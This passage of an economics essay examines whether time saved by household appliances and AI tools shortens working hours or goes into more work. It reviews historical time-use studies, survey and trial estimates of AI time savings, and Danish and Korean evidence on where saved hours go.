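| All women | 47 | 41 | 29 |
| Employed men | 2 to 4 | 10 | 16 |

The figure of 58 hours for 1900 is a projection. Ramey used the 1920s diaries to estimate how children and schooling affected a homemaker's hours, then applied the estimates to census data for other years. Because of this method, the decline up to 1960 reflects smaller families and more schooling. However, a formula fitted to the 1965 survey predicts that the 1920s women would have done 51.8 hours a week, close to the 52.7 they actually did. If washing machines and vacuum cleaners had greatly reduced the time homemakers needed, and nothing had offset the saving, the prediction should have been much too low.

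Across the whole population, including children and old people, housework rose slightly, from 16.4 hours a week per person in 1900 to 18.5 in 2005. This small change doesn't show that Americans keep a housework budget, because the average combines large changes in opposite directions. Women aged 18 to 64 cut their housework by almost 18 hours a week over the century, while men of the same ages added 13. The share of children, who do very little housework, fell from 40 to 25 per cent of the population, which also pushed the average up.

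The biggest change for women came between 1965 and 1975, when full-time homemakers' hours of work at home fell by eight a week, or seven after adjusting for changes in families and schooling. Their hours hardly changed after that. About three of the seven hours came from laundry and clothing care, and two from cooking and washing up. Ramey asks whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than washing machines and vacuum cleaners had. She also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as possible causes, and leaves the question open. Cowan later wrote that homemakers still worked fifty to sixty hours a week, which is hard to reconcile with these time-diary figures.

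Average housework time for all women also fell because more of them took jobs. Cowan estimated that employed housewives did about 35 hours of housework a week. The share of married women in the workforce rose from 24.8 per cent in 1950 to 50.1 per cent in 1980. A woman who moved from full-time housework to an office job spent less time on housework, but much of the time she saved went into paid work.

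Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, reject Vanek's conclusion outright. They analysed many of the original diaries, preserved in the US National Archives, whereas Vanek had only published tables to work from. Their comparison of rural women covers 85 years, so it includes the fall after 1965 that Ramey also found. They and Ramey can both be right that housework now takes less time, and the dispute matters most for the forty years before 1965.

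### Did the machines make the difference?

In *Appliances and their impact*, Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) used a 1997 Australian survey of appliance ownership and time use to compare households that owned particular appliances with households that didn't. Comparing decades can't isolate the effect of a washing machine, because so much else changed. They found no sign that appliances reduced women's housework, and some owners did more of it than non-owners.

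Jonathan Gershuny replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) that comparing households at one moment doesn't show what happens when a household buys a machine. A family with four children has more washing and is more likely to own a dryer. Without the dryer, it might spend even longer on laundry.

The same objection applies to the American diaries. Several of the original researchers noticed that women with electricity and plumbing did as much housework as women without them, and Ramey found the same after allowing for children and schooling. In Mississippi in 1943, black and white homemakers both spent about 53 hours a week on housework, though most of the black families had no water supply in the house. But poor families often lived in a few rooms, ate ready-made food and washed less, so the same hours may have produced very unequal results. These comparisons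 therefore don't show how long a poor family would have needed to reach a richer family's standard.

Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, argued that electricity and the appliances that followed helped free women from the home. In their model, a household decides whether to buy the new machines and whether the wife takes a job, and cheaper machines make both more likely. Cavalcanti and Tavares, in *Assessing the Engines of Liberation*, tested this by comparing appliance prices and women's employment across countries, and linked cheaper appliances to higher employment among women.

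Ramey disputes the explanation for the United States, mainly because of the timing. Electricity, running water and appliances spread mostly between 1900 and 1950, but women's housework fell twice as much after 1965 as before. And from 1900 to 1960 Americans' total hours of paid work fell relative to their hours of housework, the opposite of what the theory predicts. She also reports a criticism by Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan, who traced the result to the assumptions that people either work a fixed number of hours or not at all, and that machines and labour combine in fixed proportions at home.

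Depending on a model's assumptions, better machines can raise, lower or leave unchanged the time people spend on housework. In Ramey's model, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between appliances and labour in the home. If it is above 1, cheaper appliances shift time from housework to paid work. If it is exactly 1, the split doesn't change, and if it is below 1, housework takes a larger share. Her rough estimate from American data is 0.8.

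Cowan's view falls between the two sides. She thought most married women took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances made it physically possible to both hold a job and run a house. Even if a washing machine saved no time, it could spare a woman from hauling and wringing wet sheets, leaving her with enough energy to work eight hours in an office.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The best-known forecast for paid work came from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who speculated in 1930 that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour working week for his grandchildren's generation. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) call Keynes "wildly off quantitatively" but right that working hours would fall.

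Average yearly hours of paid work per person fell by 0.46 per cent a year between 1870 and 1998, according to a trend fitted to 25 countries, mostly in Europe and the Americas. That rate implies a fall of about 45 per cent over the whole period. Most of the earliest figures are extrapolations, though Britain's are an exception. The better data from 1950 onwards give a similar rate of 0.40 per cent a year.

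At a decline of 0.4 per cent a year, a 45-hour working week in 1930 would fall to about 30 hours by 2030. To reach the 15 hours Keynes predicted, it would have to shrink by about 1.1 per cent a year.

Boppart and Krusell use rough averages of 2 per cent a year for productivity growth (output per hour of work) and 0.4 per cent a year for the fall in hours. Output per person then grows by about 1.6 per cent a year. On these figures, people take a fifth of productivity growth as shorter hours and four fifths as more output. In the terms used for the analyst's reports, the speed elasticity of paid work is about 0.8.

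For a small speed-up, that elasticity also gives an absorption share of about 0.8, but over a century the gap between the two measures becomes large. NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* puts the rise in American labour productivity during the twentieth century at eightfold. People content with the output of 1900 could therefore have cut their working hours by seven eighths. An elasticity of 0.8 implies that hours fall by 34 per cent, which is 39 per cent of the possible saving, so the absorption share would be 0.61.

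Americans took roughly a seventh of their productivity growth as shorter hours. In Boppart and Krusell's trend for the United States, hours per person aged 14 and over fell 0.29 per cent a year from 1900 to 2005. Productivity grew about 2.1 per cent a year, which is an eightfold rise in a century. Comparing only the first and last years would probably give a smaller share, because American hours rose again after about 1980.

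These shares describe two trends that occurred together, but they don't prove that higher productivity caused the shorter hours. Boppart and Krusell assume that it did. They consider preferences under which people work slightly less as wages rise, because the income effect slightly outweighs the substitution effect, and show which preferences allow hours to keep falling at a constant rate.

Fewer hours of paid work don't always mean more leisure. Ramey and Francis, in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, calculated that extra time in school offset 70 per cent of the American decline in hours worked. Boppart and Krusell disagree, citing later data from the same two researchers that show schooling rose by less than two hours a week per person, too little to account for the decline. The calculations may differ partly because they include different people, since Ramey and Francis argued for counting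 the entire population, including children.

### Rich countries and poor ones

If higher productivity leads people to work less, adults in rich countries should work fewer hours on average than adults in poor ones. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos found this pattern in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, among both men and women and at every age and level of education. In richer countries, a smaller share of adults have jobs, and those with jobs work shorter hours.

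Taxes could explain some of this, because rich countries tax wages more heavily, which gives people less reason to work an extra hour. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, the same three economists used a model to compare taxes with income effects and concluded that income effects matter more. An older comparison of 18 countries, cited by Boppart and Krusell, found that hours were about 1 per cent lower where income per person was 10 per cent higher. That implies that people take only about a tenth of productivity growth as shorter hours, half the share in the long-run trend.

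Bick and colleagues found that better-paid workers put in fewer hours in most countries, but that in the richest countries hours are flat or rise with the wage. This counts against the expectation that a well-paid analyst will use AI to work a shorter day. It may not reflect the effect of pay itself, though, because people who mind long hours less may both work more and end up in better-paid jobs. Boppart and Krusell also cite a study by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante (2014), which used consumer data and found that hours fall as wages rise after allowing for age. Its estimates imply that people take about 18 per cent of wage growth as shorter hours, close to the historical figure.

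### The American exception

Average hours worked per person of working age in the United States showed no trend between 1950 and 2013, although productivity kept rising. On that measure, Americans took nearly all of their productivity growth as higher output rather than shorter hours. In most other rich countries, hours kept falling after World War II, especially fast in France and Germany.

The steady American average combines two opposing trends. Hours per worker kept falling, by about 0.2 per cent a year between 1970 and 2015, while a larger share of women took jobs. The hours that new workers added roughly offset the hours that individual workers saved. A person who already had a job in 1970 could therefore have ended up with a shorter working week even though the national average held steady.

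Several other factors may have kept American hours up. Edward Prescott and Richard Rogerson attribute the gap in hours with Europe to taxes, which rose more in Europe. The baby boomers also reached the ages at which people work most. Boppart and Krusell point out that median American wages have grown little since the late 1970s, as inequality widened. If most workers' pay did not rise, they had no extra income to make them want shorter hours.

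That last explanation bears directly on AI, because the historical fifth comes from a period in which wages and productivity mostly rose together.

### How long banking takes

Homemakers' hours stayed close to 52 a week for about forty years while machines spread through the house, then fell by eight hours in a decade. Paid hours fell throughout, but so slowly that a few years of data would barely show it. If productivity grows at 2 per cent a year and a fifth of that growth goes to shorter hours, a 40-hour week shrinks by about ten minutes in the first year and by an hour and a half in ten years. A six-month trial of an AI tool could therefore show people reinvesting all the time they saved, even if the long-run decline in hours was continuing.

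Working hours tend to fall in steps because contracts don't change by ten minutes each year. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 required overtime pay for many workers after 44 hours a week and, from 1940, after 40. Boppart and Krusell treat such laws and agreements as responses to what people want as they get richer, because hours have fallen for so long in so many countries. The gap in hours between France and the United States suggests that institutions can also change the pace of this decline for decades.

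Faster growth would shorten the working week more quickly only if wages kept pace. Suppose AI doubled productivity growth to 4 per cent a year and workers' pay rose with it. If workers took a fifth of the gain as shorter hours, a 40-hour week would fall to about 37 hours after ten years, compared with just over 38 at 2 per cent growth. Even if everyone's hourly output and pay suddenly doubled, the week would eventually fall only to about 35 hours.

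## How many hours AI saves, and how well that is measured

If people who use AI now work one hour less a week, they have absorbed half of a two-hour saving but four fifths of a five-hour saving. An absorption share is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of the saving. Researchers have estimated savings by asking workers for a weekly total, asking them about one task at a time, timing people as they worked, and reading telemetry (activity records that software makes automatically). Their results range from about 2 per cent of all working hours to a thirteenfold speed-up, mainly because the studies measure different things.

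### Asking for a weekly total

Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a regular online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In November 2024, they reminded AI users how many hours they had worked the week before, then asked how many more they would have needed to do the same work without generative AI. The average answer was 5.4 per cent of the hours worked, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). A third of users reported an hour or less, and a fifth reported four hours or more.

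That figure covers only people who had used AI for work in the previous week, about 21.8 per cent of workers. Everyone else saved nothing, so the share of all working hours is roughly

5.4% × 21.8% = 1.2%

The published figure is 1.4 per cent. The 21.8 per cent figure combines surveys from August and November, and the multiplication assumes users work the same hours as everyone else. If users work longer weeks, their savings are a larger share of total hours than the multiplication gives.

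*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the saving had reached 2.17 per cent of all hours by the second quarter of 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2 per cent of workers had used AI in the previous week. Dividing the first figure by the second (2.17 / 0.392) gives a saving of about 5.5 per cent of users' hours, almost the same as in 2024, so the total grew by about half because more people used AI. But newer users may use AI less, which could hide a growing saving among people who started earlier.

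The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports answers from March 2026 to nearly the same question. About 55 per cent of workers used AI for at least one of 11 tasks, and 70 per cent of those, or 38.5 per cent of all workers, had used it in the past week. This share is very close to the St. Louis figure. Among these recent users, 10 per cent said AI had saved them no time and 3 per cent said it had made their work take longer. A quarter reported saving less than an hour, 31 per cent one to two hours, 15 per cent three to four, and 15 per cent more than four.

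The average user saves about two hours, based on the middle of each range and a guess of six hours for the top group. Averaged over all workers, the saving is a little under 2 per cent of a 40-hour week. If the top group saved ten hours, the average user would save 2.6 hours, so the estimate depends a good deal on that group, whose exact answers the survey did not record.

CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* wrongly presents the Census answers as time saved on each task. If that were right, someone who used AI for five tasks in a week could save five to ten hours instead of one or two.

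### A few people with most of the hours

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, for Northeastern University between June and August 2026. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Only 9 per cent said it saved them eight hours or more, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

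An average of two hours therefore describes few people well. A worker who saves one hour may hardly notice where it went, but one who saves eight could take every Friday off if their employer agreed. About one worker in eleven accounts for most of the saved time, so what happens to it depends largely on that group.

The 9 per cent is hard to reconcile with the Census data, in which only about 6 per cent of all workers saved more than four hours, let alone eight. Lazer and colleagues used a non-random online sample, whose members may use AI more than most people. They also counted anyone who uses AI monthly, who may have been thinking of a good week rather than the last one. AI tools improved between March and the summer, but that is a short time for the number of people saving that many hours to grow so much.

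In the Northeastern survey, the average reported saving over all workers must be more than 0.96 hours a week, or 2.4 per cent of a 40-hour week, because that would be the average if everyone saved the least that their answer allows. Among users, estimates from other countries are lower than the American ones, at 2.8 per cent of hours in Denmark and 3.8 per cent among the Korean workers surveyed by Suh and Oh.

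### Asking about one task at a time

A worker who gives a weekly total has to remember every use of AI and add up the savings. In July 2026, the research institute Epoch AI instead asked 1,106 employed adults from a randomly recruited panel about ten kinds of task separately (*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). Workers said the task took less time in 37 per cent of cases where AI did part of it, and in 53 per cent of cases where AI did most or all of it.

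About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, while 3 per cent of Census respondents lost time. These figures are compatible because someone can lose time on one task and save more on others. Epoch AI also suggests that some workers spent longer because AI had freed them to do more of the task or do it better. If so, their extra time is absorbed time and isn't evidence that the tool is bad.

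*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reports that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. Answers about single tasks are hard to turn into hours without knowing how long people spend on each task.

METR, the evaluation organisation where Cunningham works, surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics, and asked how much AI sped them up rather than how many hours it saved (METR, 2026). The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast at their tasks, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and half of the respondents regularly used the same coding agent, so they are far from typical workers.

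| Source | Date and place | Base | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed | Nov 2024, US | Users in the past week | Extra hours needed without AI | 5.4% of their hours |
| St. Louis Fed | Nov 2024, US | All workers | The same, with non-users at zero | 1.4% of all hours |
| Bick and colleagues | Second quarter of 2026, US | All workers | The same | 2.2% of all hours |
| U.S. Census Bureau | Mar 2026, US | Users in the past week | Extra hours needed without AI | 31% said one to two; 15% more than four |
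| Lazer and colleagues | Jun–Aug 2026, US | All workers | Hours AI saves in a week | 33% said one or more; 9% eight or more |
| Epoch AI | Jul 2026, US | AI-assisted tasks | Does the task take less time? | Yes for 37% if AI does part, 53% if most or all |
| METR | Feb–Apr 2026, about half in US | Technical workers | Speed compared with no AI | 3 times as fast (median) |

### Why absorbing time makes the reported saving larger

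The St. Louis and Census surveys ask how long this week's work would have taken without AI. Calculating the absorption share instead requires knowing how much time AI would free if people did only the work they did before using AI.

An analyst who used to write ten reports in ten hours might need only 48 minutes for each with AI. If they still write ten, they finish in eight hours, so two hours is both the extra time they would need without AI and the time they could take off. If they work the full ten hours, they write 12.5 reports, which would have taken 12.5 hours by hand, so they report saving 2.5 hours. The gap between the two measures grows quickly as the tool gets faster. With a tool that makes reports five times as fast to write, the analyst could write 50 in ten hours and truthfully report saving 40 hours, even though stopping at ten reports would have freed only eight.

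METR (2026) makes the same distinction using the example of a programmer who used to write four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time needed to write code, and the programmer now writes four documents and eight pieces of code a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a productivity gain of 33 per cent. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50 per cent. The gain in value should fall between the two if the programmer chooses tasks well. In a second example, where AI makes writing code five times as fast, the gain is 67 per cent on the old work and 200 per cent on the new.

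This may be why METR's respondents gave a much larger figure for speed than for value. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) formalizes the argument but assumes that the worker's total time is fixed, so, like Cunningham's earlier model, it can't show whether anyone works less.

### What happens when researchers hold the stopwatch

Timing people on a task that stays the same avoids this problem, because they can't use the saved time to produce more. METR ran a trial close to this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who chose tasks from their own open-source projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). According to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, people forecast before the trial that AI would make the work 24 to 40 per cent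 faster, and the programmers still believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have improved a great deal. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the time people thought they saved and the timed result is more worrying, because the big surveys also rely on people's own estimates.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original group 18 per cent less time and the new group 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Others wouldn't take part, though METR had also cut the pay from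 $150 an hour to $50, which may have contributed. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the trial found, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

One remedy is to give everybody the same task and let everybody use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model. They were randomly assigned to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much time AI saves over working without it. But it suggests that estimates from even a year ago could be badly out of date for this kind of work.

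Outside programming, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 designers and 50 product managers three design tasks, with or without an AI tool. Among people who finished, those with the tool took about 20 per cent less time, and the managers gained more than the designers. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool. Leaving out people who didn't finish could also distort the comparison, because the tool may have changed who finished.

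A 20 per cent saving on such tasks can also be a small share of the working week. A manager who spends five hours a week on them would save one hour, or 2.5 per cent of a 40-hour week. This is partly why large savings in experiments can be consistent with small ones in surveys.

### Work that feels faster

Part of the error in surveys may come from confusing time with effort. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) describes a study of 1,237 people doing simple mental tasks. They took about as long with AI as without it, although people expected AI to be much faster. People did not make this mistake when they imagined help from another person. Participants also said the work took less effort with AI.

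In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that tasks of this kind would take them 43.3 seconds with AI, but they took 86.2. On the easy versions, AI raised the average time from 60.2 seconds to 70.2, because using the chat window took longer than doing the task. People still believed AI was faster after trying a task with it.

Results from one-minute tasks generalize poorly to long reports, where typing a request is a small part of the work. But if people judge time by effort, an analyst who works the usual hours and ends the day less tired might report in a survey that AI saved two hours.

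Overestimating the hours AI saves also overstates the share of them that goes into more work. Suppose users report saving 2.2 hours a week and their working week has fallen by half an hour. The other 1.7 hours appear to have gone into more work, which gives an absorption share of 0.77. If AI really saved them only 1.1 hours, just 0.6 hours went into more work, and the share is 0.55.

Surveys can also miss savings. In the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025), Bick points out that firms may automate a task completely and lay off the people who did it. A survey of the firm's workers would then exclude those people, even though the employer saved all of their hours.

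### Time that moves to someone else

Even accurate timing of a task can give the wrong saving if it leaves out later work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, contrasts a "stopwatch view", which compares the time for a task with and without the tool, with a ledger view that also counts what happens afterwards. Some of the time saved on writing is then spent on reading, or by whoever later finds the mistake.

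Suppose the analyst saves 12 minutes on each of ten reports, two hours in all, but one report contains an error that they wouldn't have made by hand. If a colleague spends an hour and a half finding and fixing it, the firm has saved half an hour. The analyst would still report saving two hours. Lijo calls the cost of an error that would cancel a tool's savings the "breakeven defect cost". Here it is two hours of the colleague's time, if the analyst and the colleague are paid the same.

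Workers in Epoch AI's survey used 66 per cent of AI output unchanged or with minor edits. That could mean most of it was good, or that people weren't checking it closely. Epoch AI found no consistent link between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

AI can also reduce one person's hours while adding to another's. One in five workers said that AI now handles a task they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The person who runs the tool may work slightly longer, as housewives did when a washing machine replaced the laundress, while the contractor loses several paid hours. A survey of only the tool's users would then show lost time, even though total hours fell.

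### When an agent works through the night

AI agents carry out many steps of a task without a person guiding each one. By May 2026, according to METR, coding agents could complete some software projects that would take a person days or even weeks. An agent that finishes a three-day project overnight saves its user three working days only if the user would otherwise have spent those days on it.

Because few people now want to do long programming tasks by hand, researchers have turned to transcripts of agent sessions. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, recorded in January 2026 with the coding agent Claude Code. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each session. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent and got time savings factors from about 1.5 to 13.

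METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound. It checked eight pieces of code from one staff member, who would have written only about half of them without AI. The rest made up about 47 per cent of the hours that the work was estimated to take by hand. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that adds little value and that people do only because AI has made it easy. The factors also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours, then spends four hours in meetings, does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, which is a factor of 2.5 for the whole day.

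The time people spend supervising agents is also hard to measure. METR counted ten minutes of work for every ten-minute window in which the person typed a message. This overcounts the time of someone who types one line and leaves, and may miss half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing. Many people also run several agents at once. The staff member with the highest factor had at least 2.3 running on average, and METR counted each window once however many were active. Programmers in the second trial often worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

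Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI on 8 per cent of their working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different, so Epoch AI calls the estimates an upper bound on the time saved.

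Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to build an interactive dashboard overnight. The analyst spends 20 minutes writing the instructions and 70 minutes checking the result, or an hour and a half in total. If the analyst would otherwise have spent 20 hours building the dashboard by hand, the agent has saved 18.5 hours. If the analyst would otherwise have spent two hours on a simple chart, it has saved half an hour. If the analyst would have made no chart at all, the agent has added an hour and a half of work.

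## What workers say they do with the time

Two large surveys of workers, in Denmark and South Korea, appear to conflict on where the hours saved by AI go. Most of the Danish workers expected to move on to other tasks, whereas the Korean researchers concluded that workers mainly took the time as on-the-job leisure.

### Eleven occupations in Denmark

In late 2024 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard invited 115,000 Danish workers to take a survey about AI chatbots, and about 25,000 completed it. The respondents came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including office clerks, teachers, accountants and software developers. Statistics Denmark sent the invitations and matched the answers to official records of each person's monthly pay and hours.

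Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, estimated that users saved an average of 2.8 per cent of their working hours, or about 67 minutes in a 40-hour week. They reported that 80 per cent of users moved the time to other tasks, 25 per cent spent it on the same task, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. A revision of the paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), raised the share for other tasks to 85 per cent. Both versions use the same answers from late 2024, so the increase comes from how the shares were calculated. The 2025 figures are predictions for a worker with average characteristics, while the 2026 figures are simple shares of the users who said they had saved time.

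| Occupation | Hours saved | More of the same tasks | Other tasks | Breaks | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 6.1% | 34% | 86% | 9% | 8% |
| Software development | 5.6% | 37% | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| Human resources | 3.5% | 22% | 90% | 9% | 7% |
| Customer support | 3.0% | 37% | 78% | 9% | 8% |
| Financial advice | 1.9% | 30% | 87% | 3% | 2% |
| Teaching | 0.7% | 15% | 85% | 10% | 4% |
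| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 29% | 85% | 7% | 6% |

In every occupation, workers most often said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Teachers were the least likely to say they did more of the same task, perhaps because a teacher who marks essays faster doesn't get more essays to mark.

The questionnaire asked people what they "expect to" do if a chatbot saves time on a task. Humlum and Vestergaard present the answers as what workers did, but someone could expect to start on the next task and then spend ten minutes reading the news. The second-most-popular answer, to "complete more of the same tasks", also doesn't always mean that the task absorbed the saved time. An analyst who goes from ten reports in ten hours to eleven in nine hours is completing more reports but spending less time on them.

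### Shares of people and shares of hours

People could choose more than one answer, so the shares for all occupations add up to 127 per cent. They do not show that 85 per cent of the saved hours went to other tasks.

Suppose two clerks each save an hour a week. One spends all of it on other tasks, while the other spends 15 minutes on other tasks and adds 45 minutes to lunch breaks. Together they spend 62.5 per cent of the saved time on other tasks and 37.5 per cent on breaks. The survey would record 100 per cent for "other tasks" and 50 per cent for breaks, because both clerks would choose the first answer and one would also choose the second.

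The answers put a rough limit on the share of saved time that went to breaks and leisure. If nobody chose both, 13 per cent of these users chose one or the other. If everyone also saved the same amount of time, at most 13 per cent of the saved hours went to breaks and leisure, and less if those people also did some extra work. The share could be higher if people who take time off tend to save more time than others. The table offers slight evidence of this, since marketers and developers save the most time and are a little more likely than average to expect leisure.

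### Other tasks, including new ones

Although most users expected to spend the time on other tasks, only 17 per cent said that chatbots had increased their workload. Both can be true, because many people already have work waiting, such as unanswered emails or a report due next week, and getting to it sooner doesn't feel like having more to do.

Some of the extra work exists only because of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard asked users to describe their new tasks, and about 35 per cent of the AI-related ones involved checking a chatbot's output or making sure its use followed the rules. Another 26 per cent involved fitting the tools into how the workplace operates. Lawyers wrote policies on AI use, and teachers tried to detect homework written by chatbots. About 10 per cent of teachers who had never used a chatbot for work reported extra work of this kind.

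An hour spent looking for AI-written essays is work time, but it adds nothing to what the school achieved before chatbots existed. It would make more sense to subtract that hour from the time AI saves than to count it as reinvested. The survey can't show how many of the saved hours went to tasks like this, but people who reported larger time savings were more likely to report new tasks. This could mean that the tools created work for their heaviest users, or that people with time to spare were given more to do.

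### What the pay and hours records add

Humlum and Vestergaard used the Danish registers to check whether chatbot users ended up with shorter weeks. They compared users with similar workers in the same occupation who did not use chatbots, before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Users already earned more than non-users before then, but the gap did not widen afterwards. By December 2024, the estimated effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. The 2025 version of the paper, which used data up to June 2024 and a different comparison group, had ruled out effects above 1 per cent.

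A limit of 2 per cent is loose when the average saving is 3 per cent. In a 40-hour week, the saving is 72 minutes and the limit is 48. The records therefore show that workers did not turn the whole saving into shorter recorded hours, but they could have taken up to two-thirds of it as free time without being detected. If workers had overestimated their savings by a factor of two, the real saving would be 36 minutes, and the records could not rule out that they took all of it as free time.

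The results for heavy users are more informative, because someone who saves more than an hour a day would have a noticeably shorter week if they took the time off. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in earnings or hours among people who reported savings that large. But the recorded hours for many salaried staff may be contract hours, so if a developer leaves at three on Fridays with the manager's permission, the shorter week would probably not appear in the data.

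Employers don't seem to have used the saved time to cut total hours either. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had the same trend in hours as those that didn't, again to within 2 per cent, so there is no sign that they were leaving more posts empty. This comparison would miss a change that affected all workplaces equally, but the 11 occupations' combined share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20 per cent, which makes a large fall unlikely.

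Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in 2025 that only 3 to 7 per cent of workers' productivity gains reached their earnings. With a productivity gain of 2.8 per cent, someone on £3,000 a month would get between £2.50 and £6 more a month. Nearly 98 per cent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. If hourly pay hardly changes, the income and substitution effects are too small to give people much reason to change their hours, so steady hours in Denmark are poor evidence that people keep their time budgets constant.

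AI users who changed occupation after ChatGPT appeared saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people in Denmark. This doesn't suggest that they used the change to negotiate a shorter week, although many people change occupation for better pay whether or not they use AI.

### The Korean case for on-the-job leisure

Suh and Oh surveyed Korean workers in May and June 2025 about both the time they saved and their output. They reasoned that if people used saved time to get more done, those who saved the most should report the largest rise in output. Among people who had used AI in the previous week, the correlation between the two was practically zero (0.008), and adjusting for age, education, occupation and industry made no difference. They concluded that workers captured the gains "primarily as on-the-job leisure".

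Their own figures for leisure are too small to support "primarily". Suppose an AI user spends 40 hours a week at work, including four hours of breaks and idling. The average saving of 3.8 per cent of working time would be 82 minutes of the remaining 36 hours. Leisure's share of time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points. There are two simple ways to reconcile these figures.

| Assumption | More on-the-job leisure | Other tasks | Going home earlier |
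|---|---|---|---|
| The worker still spends 40 hours at work | 31 minutes | 51 minutes | None |
| The worker takes on no other tasks | 25 minutes | None | 57 minutes |

On-the-job leisure takes less than 40 per cent of the saved time in both cases. Measured against all paid work, the absorption share is 0.62 in the first case and zero in the second, and the averages that Suh and Oh report don't show which is closer to the truth. In the first case, much as in the Danish answers, most of the saved time goes to other tasks and a smaller part to breaks.

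Suh and Oh also found that people who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output had not changed. This fits their conclusion, but the link is modest. A saving of 10 per cent went with a rise of about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Someone might also be happier just because they no longer have to format spreadsheets, even if they spend all the saved time working.

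### Why output and time saved might not rise together

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who put saved time back into the same task may not report any saving. The survey asked how AI had changed the weekly hours that each task took. Two analysts might both write reports 25 per cent faster with AI. If one writes as many reports as before, she reports a 20 per cent time saving and no change in output. If the other spends as many hours on reports as before, he reports a 25 per cent rise in output and no time saving, even though he has reinvested all the time he saved. Between these two, the analyst who reports saving more time has the smaller rise in output.

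A mixture of people like these would produce a negative correlation. People who saved time and also got more done would raise it, and the two effects could cancel out. A correlation of zero is therefore compatible with many workers reinvesting their time. It would be better evidence of idling if everyone had given the time saved per report, but the question could be read in two ways.

The output figures also have problems. Some 36.1 per cent of users said they produced less than before they had AI, and about 40 per cent of those blamed unfamiliarity with the tools. It is hard to believe that AI made over a third of its users less productive while saving the average user an hour and a half a week. Users rated their "individual output volume" on a scale where 100 was the level before AI. Someone who lets AI write a third of their reports might have answered 67, counting only the reports they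 still write themselves. If many people answered this way, the output figures would be noisy, and noise tends to push a correlation towards zero even when the true relationship is strong.

If those workers did produce less, part of the time they saved came from doing less work rather than from working more efficiently. An analyst who writes nine reports instead of ten would have more free time even without AI.

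### Who turned saved time into output

Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026) analysed the same survey further in *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?"), published that June by the Bank of Korea, where Suh and Oh work. They again found no overall correlation between time saved and output, but the relationship differed between groups. For each percentage point of time saved, output rose by 1.0 point more among self-employed people than among employees, 0.7 points more among professionals than among office workers, 0.6 points more among people under 40 than among those over 50, and 0.5 points more among people who used AI more than most.

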